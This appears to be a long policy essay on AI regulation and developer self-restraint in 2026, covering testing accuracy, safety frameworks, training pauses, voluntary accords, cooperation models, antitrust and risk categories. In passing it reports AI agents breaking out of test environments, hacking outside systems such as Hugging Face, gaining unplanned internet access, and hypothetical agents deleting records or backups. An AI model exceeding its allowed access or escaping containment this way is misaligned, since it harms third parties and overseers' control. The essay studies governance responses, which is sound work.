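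### Rules can demand only what tests can measure

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a regulator blocks every model that fails its test.

| Test | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of dangerous models and fails 20% of safe ones | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| Catches 96% and fails 2% | 48 | 19 | 2 |

With the weaker test, the regulator is wrong about five of every six models it blocks. Companies would challenge its decisions in court, and politicians would press it to act only on stronger evidence, which would let more dangerous models through. With the better test, about 72% of the blocked models are dangerous, so the regulator can use the same legal power much more easily.

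Technical and institutional remedies depend on each other. If researchers cannot tell whether a model is misaligned, a legislature cannot fix that by requiring a test. Writing a poor test into law may make matters worse, because developers will train their models to pass it. METR judged Anthropic's methods for ruling out misalignment inadequate, and an agency with fewer experts would be unlikely to do better soon. Working out what happened after an accident can also be difficult. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

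In reactions to the July bill published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy organisation Fathom, says that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He instead favours competing private verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose the verifier, it could also reward the most lenient one. Real-world results are also weak evidence of how well a verifier prevents disasters so rare that most verifiers would never see one.

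Rules can still help where measurement is poor. They can require isolated test environments, complete logs and retained records, which an inspector can verify. They can also produce data for developing better tests. From January 2027, for example, California must publish an annual summary of the critical incidents that developers report.

A legislature also has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If the regulator must prove a model dangerous before blocking it, the developer can release it. Requiring the developer to prove safety would instead delay the release, and would give each developer a commercial reason to pay for better tests. This is closer to how aviation regulation works, but if applied strictly to today's frontier models, it might stop nearly every release.

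### Capture, small companies, paperwork and foreign rivals

When Amodei published his November outline, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their commercial advantage.

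The companies' motives deserve suspicion, but a self-interested proposal can still reduce accidents, so it is more useful to look at what each provision does. A licence that only a rich company can afford protects incumbents, and so does a rule that bans open weights regardless of test results. A duty that applies only above a high revenue threshold mostly burdens incumbents. Regulatory capture can also make rules too lenient, as with the FAA's reliance on Boeing, and this probably adds more to accident risk than protecting incumbents does. Government evaluators with their own budget offer some protection against capture, although they may hope to work for the companies later.

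Small companies can fairly object to fixed testing costs. A $20 million round of tests would cost 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 addresses this by reserving its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act also had tiers. This leaves a gap, because a small company might build a dangerous model. According to SB 53's findings, smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and further legislation may then be necessary.

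The complaint that rules produce paperwork instead of safety fits the present state laws. They require documents, and a developer can comply by writing a vague framework and following it. Because SB 53 punishes false statements about compliance, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Publishing the frameworks has some value, since customers and journalists can compare them and notice when a company weakens one. But only rules that specify the tests, or let an independent evaluator choose them, would stop developers from competing to test less.

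Testing rules are hardest to enforce on developers abroad. A country can make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there, as the EU does, but it cannot recall downloaded weights or inspect a laboratory overseas. How much this matters depends on how long testing delays domestic developers. Suppose American developers are three months ahead of their foreign rivals and a testing requirement delays each release by a month. Their lead in released products falls to two months and stays there, as long as research continues during the tests. A requirement that also delayed training or internal use would reduce the lead with each new generation of models, and the country would eventually need its rivals to accept the same rule.

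## Agreements and self-imposed limits among developers

Developers can also limit themselves without waiting for legislation. One company can set its own rules and follow them whatever its rivals do, or several can agree on a common standard. A company that acts alone may lose ground to its rivals, and an agreement prevents this only if the others comply.

### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

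Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later.

Both companies later added exceptions for cases where a rival does less. In a footnote to its October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI announced in April 2025 that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after confirming that the rival had done this, publicly acknowledging the change, and judging that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,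 and it would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose two companies have such a clause and rate their safeguards at 8 and 6 on some scale. The first may drop to just above 6, but the second may not lower its own in response. If a third company with no framework releases a similar model with safeguards of 2, both may drop to just above 2.

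The exception makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist seeking help with a weapon will use the least protected model, so strict safeguards on the others achieve little. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment does the same damage whether or not a rival's agents are poorly contained too. If a company lets its own chance of such an accident rise from 1% to 3%, it adds two percentage points of risk regardless of what its rivals do.

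Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. It dropped the promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in October.

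This is direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company cited its rivals as the reason. OpenAI has since strengthened its commitments. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, and by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

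Developers also held back in practice that year, beyond OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Restraint | Duration | Background or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
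| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for capability research | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve its successors |

Anthropic's six-week delay is the most interesting of these because no accident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company acted proactively and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred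 news of a faster launch.

The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will matter much less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the project's model gives a median of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one stage of training, but its other research continues. If a developer made no progress for six weeks, a rival would get about 30% ahead in time horizon on METR's trend, whereas a three-day delay would put the rival less than 2% ahead.

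The 14-day wait is shorter but could have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the takeoff period, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

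A brief delay can still prevent an accident if engineers use it to find a hole in a test environment. But outsiders cannot easily check how a company uses the time, or whether it has delayed anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is plausible, but relying on employees to expose deception is a weak way to verify a company's most expensive safety decision.

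OpenAI's record that autumn was also mixed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

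### Competing to be safer

Amodei argues that rivalry can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and he asks them to explain their choice to the employers they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those employers nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

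The spread of outside evaluators fits this account. In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI announced its own pilot two months later. But OpenAI had just had several embarrassing accidents and faced demands for legislation, so it had other reasons to admit evaluators.

Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this tradeoff is bad because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. On that view, rivals that follow Anthropic's example copy both its speed and its inadequate precautions. Competition for staff also spreads only practices that staff can see and care about. It might spread the use of outside evaluators more easily than an extra month of tedious testing.

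### What makes cooperation stable

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: each developer trusts the others to cooperate (high trust), gains a lot if all of them do (shared upside), loses little if it cooperates alone (low exposure), and gains little by cheating on the others (low advantage), and everyone suffers if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

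For example, suppose two developers each earn $100 million if both test thoroughly and $80 million if both skip the tests. If only one tests, it earns $70 million and the other earns $90 million. Skipping alone pays less than joint testing here because accidents scare customers away. A developer that expects its rival to test with probability *p* should test if

100*p* + 70(1 − *p*) > 90*p* + 80(1 − *p*)

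which means that *p* must exceed 50%. The other four conditions lower the amount of trust it needs.

| Change of $5 million | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Shared upside: both earn $105 million if both test | 40% |
| Low exposure: a developer that tests alone earns $75 million | 33% |
| Low advantage: a developer that skips alone earns $85 million | 40% |
| Shared downside: both earn $75 million if both skip | 33% |

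Trust helps only if a developer would rather test when its rival tests. If it does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does, even complete trust is not enough, and the developers have to change the incentives, for instance by penalizing skipped tests. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research, more openness to outside oversight, rewards for high standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development that make rivals seem more hostile than they are.

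### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two agreements from autumn 2026 cover safety work at the leading companies. Mascellino (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and The Next Web (2026) describes the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

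| | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada |
| Notable absences | All Chinese developers | The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta |
| Duties | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
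| Verification | An auditor that each company appoints | No common risk limits to check against |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Accord deals with accidents more directly than most laws do. The companies agreed to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. The controls also apply during training, before California's reporting duties for new models begin.

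The Accord is weak on verification and enforcement. Each company appoints its own auditor, and factory auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution under the same arrangement. The companies do not have to publish the results, as Gan points out, so they may learn little about whether their rivals are complying. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices, so it changes less than it seems to. One of these practices, isolating models from the internet, had already failed in the Hugging Face incident.

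Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei's description fits the text better, since the signatories will still have to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledge that turning the measures into law may make sense. The Accord could become much more useful if those meetings produce a specific test that every company must run.

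The Paris Call extends beyond the United States but requires less. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate. The shared alerts are its most promising part, since a company that learns how a rival's agent escaped can easily check its own systems for the same fault. Neither agreement reduces what a company loses by being careful when its rivals are not, or makes cheating less profitable.

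### One company's restraint in Gan's model

Gan used his scenario of three racing companies to estimate what one company achieves by holding back. All three start by spending half their computing power on capability research, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Research share of the company that holds back | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if only this company holds back | Catastrophe if a rule binds all three |
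|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one company's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Most of that comes from the company's own caution. In Gan's equations, if one company cut its research to 0.06% and its rivals changed nothing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it only a little further, to 57%.

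The rivals slow down slightly because they have less to gain by hurrying. Let Π be the prize, *B* what a company has whether or not it wins, and *p* its chance of winning. With κ as the contest sensitivity, a month's head start raises the company's expected reward by a fraction of about

κΠ*p*(1 − *p*)/(Π*p* + *B*)

Gan sets the prize, Π, at three times *B*. When three companies are level, each one's chance of winning, *p*, is a third and the gain is 2.5%. When one company drops far behind, the other two each have nearly an even chance and the gain falls only to about 2.3%, so the race continues at almost the same speed. If the prize were smaller relative to *B*, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

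Under Gan's equations, cutting research to 0.06% would reduce the company's chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the better odds of avoiding catastrophe. But if it cut research only to 10%, it would finish about ten months later and its expected payoff would stay roughly the same. A company that has chosen its best speed loses little by slowing down slightly, because the gains and losses from another month nearly cancel. Moderate restraint is therefore compatible with a race, at least when the danger is this high.

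Without enforcement, the three companies would not keep a pledge to move at the common speed that is best for them jointly. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the danger by far less than a racing company needs to justify waiting, so each would speed up again.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed, so the reward for arriving first is unchanged. Audits could still reduce danger by making companies do more safety research, although in his model the companies partly offset the gain by racing faster. His conclusion about speed follows almost directly from his assumptions. The model does not cover whether an auditor would notice a badly isolated test environment, which is how the Accord could prevent the kind of accident that happened in 2026.

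### Promises with penalties

A company can make a safety promise more believable by agreeing to be punished for breaking it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model developers who can choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution penalize only those who sign the agreement and then break it. They find that this approach works well across the short races they study. Punishing every developer that takes risks can do harm, because it also slows work whose benefits outweigh its dangers.

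In the earlier example, two developers each earn $95 million if both test and $90 million if both skip. A developer that skips while the other tests earns $110 million, so a promise to test is not enough on its own. Each developer could also deposit money that it loses if it skips the tests. The deposit works like the regulator's fine in that example, so both keep their promise if the deposit exceeds the $15 million gained by skipping and somebody is certain to notice a skipped test.

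A developer might refuse to sign and hope that its rival tests anyway. The agreement can prevent this by taking effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses then expects its rival to skip testing too, so it earns $90 million by refusing, compared with $95 million by signing. This is harder to arrange among many developers, because a single refusal releases everyone.

California's SB 53 already allows fines against a company that violates its own published framework. The Accord has no such penalty, although the companies could add one by contract. They would also need someone they all trust to decide when a company had broken its commitments.

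### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. It makes losing the race to develop AI less painful. Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain by joining, even though the winner gives away part of its profit.

In the earlier race between a team with an ability of 0.8 and one with 0.5, a promise to donate half of the prize cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. By the model's formulas, it also raises the stronger team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.81 and the weaker team's from 0.2 to 0.54. The stronger team gains because it is far more likely to have any winnings, even though it gives half of them away. A promise to donate about 56% would remove the risk entirely in this example.

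The calculation again assumes that the companies value the donations highly. A company that considered donated money a complete loss would have much less reason to join. Bova and colleagues also find that companies benefit most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. As in the deposit example, the clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed.

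Enforcement is the hardest part. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to disrupt the court case against it. Companies can change even ordinary promises. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

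A windfall clause also does little to prevent ordinary accidents. It reduces risk by making companies less desperate to win a race in which a disaster would ruin everyone. A company deciding this week whether to check a test environment is thinking about next month's sales, not its share of a future windfall.

### Competition law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, because customers then pay more or wait longer. Courts are usually more lenient about joint research and technical standards, and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to isolate test environments in the same way looks like a technical standard, while an agreement to release nothing before January looks much more like a cartel. A minimum testing period of 30 days falls between the two, since it makes products safer but also delays them.

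Developers that agree to slow AI development together risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case accusing the four companies of doing so, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports on an attempt to pass one within a larger bill.

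Critics suspect that the companies mainly want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity because they were asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The two requests are compatible, since either a law or an agreement could keep careful companies from falling behind competitors. But a broad exemption could also let companies delay cheaper products or divide up customers in the name of safety.

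Companies can probably do a good deal of joint safety work under existing law. Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* presents the view of Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, that the law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. This matters most for sharing tests and reporting incidents. A statute is a safer way to limit the speed of development, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with one another. A company that slows down on its own has not made an agreement either, which may be one reason the restraints of 2026 were unilateral.

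### Does competition always win?

Competition does not always make developers drop safety precautions that slow them down. In 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while its rivals kept working, and Anthropic delayed its next model even though no accident had forced it to.

These examples are weak evidence against the more modest claim that competition limits how careful a developer can be. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that it had to fix anyway, under public scrutiny. Anthropic's delay may set it back by only a few days, and Gan's companies could tolerate far longer delays. Anthropic's leaders also do not rely on restraint alone. Nine months before the delay, the company had loosened its main safety promise because of its rivals. Amodei now asks for binding rules and concedes that the commercial "race to the bottom is very real".

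None of the restraints of 2026 required a developer to give up its lead to stay careful, or to keep a burdensome safeguard for months after a rival had dropped it, either of which would be a harder test.

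## Whether kinds of risk still match kinds of remedy

Most of the pauses and promises of 2026 concerned precautions that developers already knew how to take, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet. They fit badly into a common scheme in which engineers prevent accidents, restrictions on access prevent misuse, and governance deals with structural risk.

Suppose a company's engineers have built a test that would expose a fault, but the company skips it to release a model a week sooner, and the model then deletes a customer's records. This was an accident, because nobody intended the harm. The remedy has to include whatever would have made the company run the test, such as a likely lawsuit, a regulator, or a rival that also had to wait.

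### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that it is misleading to divide existential risks ("x-risks"), such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He thinks calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built the technology, because it suggests the disaster was unpredictable when they had failed to take an obvious danger seriously. He finds "misuse" no better, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some extra risk for a large personal gain. He expects any industry that can do great harm to outsiders to be negligent unless regulation prevents it. He later added that he mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

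Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often do assign blame for what they call an "accident", as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the term that removes blame, because it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

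Other readers of Krueger's post argued from the ordinary use of the word "accident". One pointed out that road safety specialists are giving it up because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the substitute "recklessness risk" had its own problem, because researchers who did not feel reckless at work would assume the warning was for someone else.

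People can blame Boeing whatever they call the crashes, so the connotations of "accident" matter less than its definitions, which conflict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and includes cases where developers "are not careful about the learning process". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines them more narrowly, as happening despite developers' good intentions and "reasonable safety practices". On that definition, the company that skipped its test has not had an accident. It has not committed misuse either, so its failure has no obvious place in the scheme.

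The narrow definition is hard to apply even to the paper's own example, the space shuttle Challenger, whose explosion in 1986 killed seven people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the launch went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws.

### Categories that overlap

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. The essay lists the Uber crash as both an accident and a risk with structural causes. It also describes a danger that involves neither malice nor incompetence, in which companies hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot stay competitive otherwise.

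If the categories overlap like this, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The essay instead suggests asking how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. That question is more useful for deciding how to spend a budget, because the answer can differ between two accidents that look alike.

A comment under the essay offers a finer scale, borrowed from law:

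| Legal term | What the person knew about the harm |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted it to happen |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew it might happen |
| Negligence | Should have known it might happen |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

This scale is useful for assigning blame but a poor guide to prevention. Two companies may be equally reckless in skipping a test, one because nothing penalises it for doing so and the other because it would lose its customers to a faster rival if it took the time to test. A fine might be enough to change the first company's behaviour, but the second may need a rule that also binds its rivals.

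Hendrycks and colleagues separate these two problems better. They divide catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. For races they recommend regulation, international coordination and perhaps public control of the most general systems. For organisational failures they recommend audits, several layers of defence and a stronger safety culture.

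Hendrycks and colleagues treat races and organisational failures as separate risks because disasters also happen without rivals. The space race had largely faded by the time of the Challenger launch. The Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the military laboratory whose accidental release of anthrax in 1979 killed at least 66 people. An agreement among competitors would have prevented none of these disasters. But the organisations were not necessarily free of pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that NASA's wish to keep up its pace of launches had overtaken its concern for safety.

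*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to society from AI by who is accountable. If a system's creators did not expect it to pose a substantial risk, the harm it does is "worse than expected". If they did expect this and went ahead for profit, the category is "willful indifference". In the paper's story about willful indifference, a company's automated experiments learn to win users by making them cause each other problems that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. Critch and Russell conclude that researchers must provide safe methods and that society must turn those methods into norms "that cannot be ignored".

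This comes closest to classifying the skipped test. It still groups a company that does not care with one that cares but would lose too much by waiting.

### The best case for sorting by immediate cause

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the strongest modern defence of something like the simple scheme. Its co-author Allan Dafoe had helped to introduce the structural view six years earlier. The paper groups risks by the kind of work that reduces them, and splits accident risk into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the AI system in some sense knows that its developers would not want the result, as when it flatters a user. In a mistake, it does not know this, as when a system took a joke seriously and recommended putting glue on pizza.

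Classifying risks by their immediate cause helps researchers decide what to work on. In principle, they can find misalignment by examining the model, whereas a mistake depends on facts about the world that the model lacked. An interpretability researcher cannot end a commercial race but can look for signs of deception inside a model, so it makes sense to give them a problem defined this way.

Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also warn that their grouping of risks is "not a categorization", because many real cases will combine several kinds of risk and need several kinds of measure.

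Shah and colleagues' defence is weakest on mistakes, which they leave out of the rest of their paper. They expect ordinary safety engineering to keep severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, "as long as we continue to apply" it. Critics doubt that developers will. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem for military AI, where competition could lead to deployment despite the risks. Their optimism about other uses is easier to accept because they consider only harm on the scale of humanity, which skipping a test of office software would hardly ever cause.

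Their definition of structural risk has a related gap. It covers harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Running the skipped test would have prevented the harm, so the definition excludes this case. The case counts as technical instead, even though the technical problem was already solved.

### Whether anyone held the stronger version

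It is hard to find anyone who claims that engineering alone will prevent accidents. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they "strongly support" work on economics and policy, and presented accidents as one class of problem among several. Dario Amodei now asks for binding rules. When Byrnes asked for specific examples of the thinking Krueger objected to, Krueger replied that it came up regularly but he could not point to one particular conversation.

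A mild version does appear in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database whose March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems' actions through technical standards. That is a direct match of cause to remedy. But they acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was either an interaction of this kind or unclear. The database also lists competitive dynamics and failures of governance separately from technical faults. (It counts what people have written about, so it cannot show how often each kind of harm occurs.)

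The stronger version therefore looks more like a planning habit than a position people defend. It can still waste money, because a funder that treats every accident as a research problem will pay for new methods while developers leave the old ones unused.

### Three questions to ask about an accident

The name of a risk is a poor guide to its remedy. Asking three questions in order, and stopping at the first "no", works better.

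| Question | What is missing if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Did anyone know of a fix, or of a test that would have exposed the fault? | Research, and limits on what the system may do in the meantime |
| Did the person who could apply it have a reason to? | Liability, regulation or better-informed customers |
| Could that person afford to? | A common rule, an agreement among rivals or a cheaper fix |

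A hospital's ordering agent and a supplier's sales agent come from different developers, and each has passed every test its developer could think of. Nobody knew that each agent would treat the other's corrections as errors. When the two deal with each other, they cancel a month's supply of an antibiotic, and a ward runs out.

A heavier fine could not have revealed this fault to either developer. Researchers first have to learn how agents fail when they interact, and only 7% of the frameworks in Slattery and colleagues' database cover that subject. Some precautions work even against unknown faults. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action before it takes effect, and moving to riskier uses in stages. If a pharmacist had needed to approve each cancellation, the ward would have kept its antibiotics. So a developer that says nobody could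 have foreseen a fault should also have to explain why it took no general precautions.

**Somebody knew but had no reason to act.** A profitable company with no close rival sells a research agent that sends so many requests to small websites that some of them crash. Its engineers could fix this for $200,000. The website owners lose $3 million a year in total, but few know the cause, so the company expects to pay only 1% of that, or $30,000. Its customers get their research and notice nothing.

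More research on reliability would not help here. The company will fix the agent once it expects to pay more than about 7% of the damage, or once a regulator threatens a large enough fine.

**A willing developer may be unable to afford safety testing.** For example, a company might want to spend six weeks testing a coding agent that occasionally deletes backups. This would save it $8 million in expected losses from accidents, but it would give up $25 million, of which $5 million is the cost of the tests and $20 million is business that rivals would take during the six weeks.

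If every rival also had to test, the company would lose no business and would come out $3 million ahead. Heavier liability could work too, but it would have to add more than $17 million to the company's expected losses. Although the fix is already known, engineers can also help by using automation to shorten the delay. If the company then lost less than $3 million of business, it could afford to test without any new law. Technical work can therefore solve a problem caused by competition. The law can also help solve an engineering problem by making somebody pay for the research.

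Executives have a motive to claim that they cannot afford a precaution when they do not want it. One check is whether they support a rule that would also bind their rivals. A company that really wants to test should welcome such a rule, though a large company might also welcome it because it burdens smaller competitors.

### When every answer is "yes"

Some accidents happen even though people knew the fix, had good reason to apply it and could easily have done so. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments come close to this, since checking them would have taken little effort.

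In such cases the fault usually lies in how an organisation makes decisions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story of such a drift, in which a company's chief risk officer warns that the safeguards are too weak for the next model. The other executives answer that competitors do less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. When the officer asks to delay a later model, the chief executive replies that nothing went wrong after the last warning. The risk officer has a reason to act but lacks the authority, so the company needs to change who can stop a launch.

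Drift is especially dangerous because it can weaken several precautions at once. Suppose a company has three independent checks, and each misses one fault in ten. One fault in a thousand gets past all three. If a rushed schedule makes each check miss three faults in ten, 27 in a thousand get through. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend layered precautions like these, often drawn as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that this model treats failures as random, when they depend on how the whole system is built. It recommends removing a danger from the design rather than adding another check.

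The same paper distinguishes accidents from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to accidents. An unnoticed internet connection in a test environment is a hazard from the day someone sets up the environment. An inspector who finds it can ask the three questions before it causes an accident, while the engineers still remember what they did and are not defending a lawsuit.
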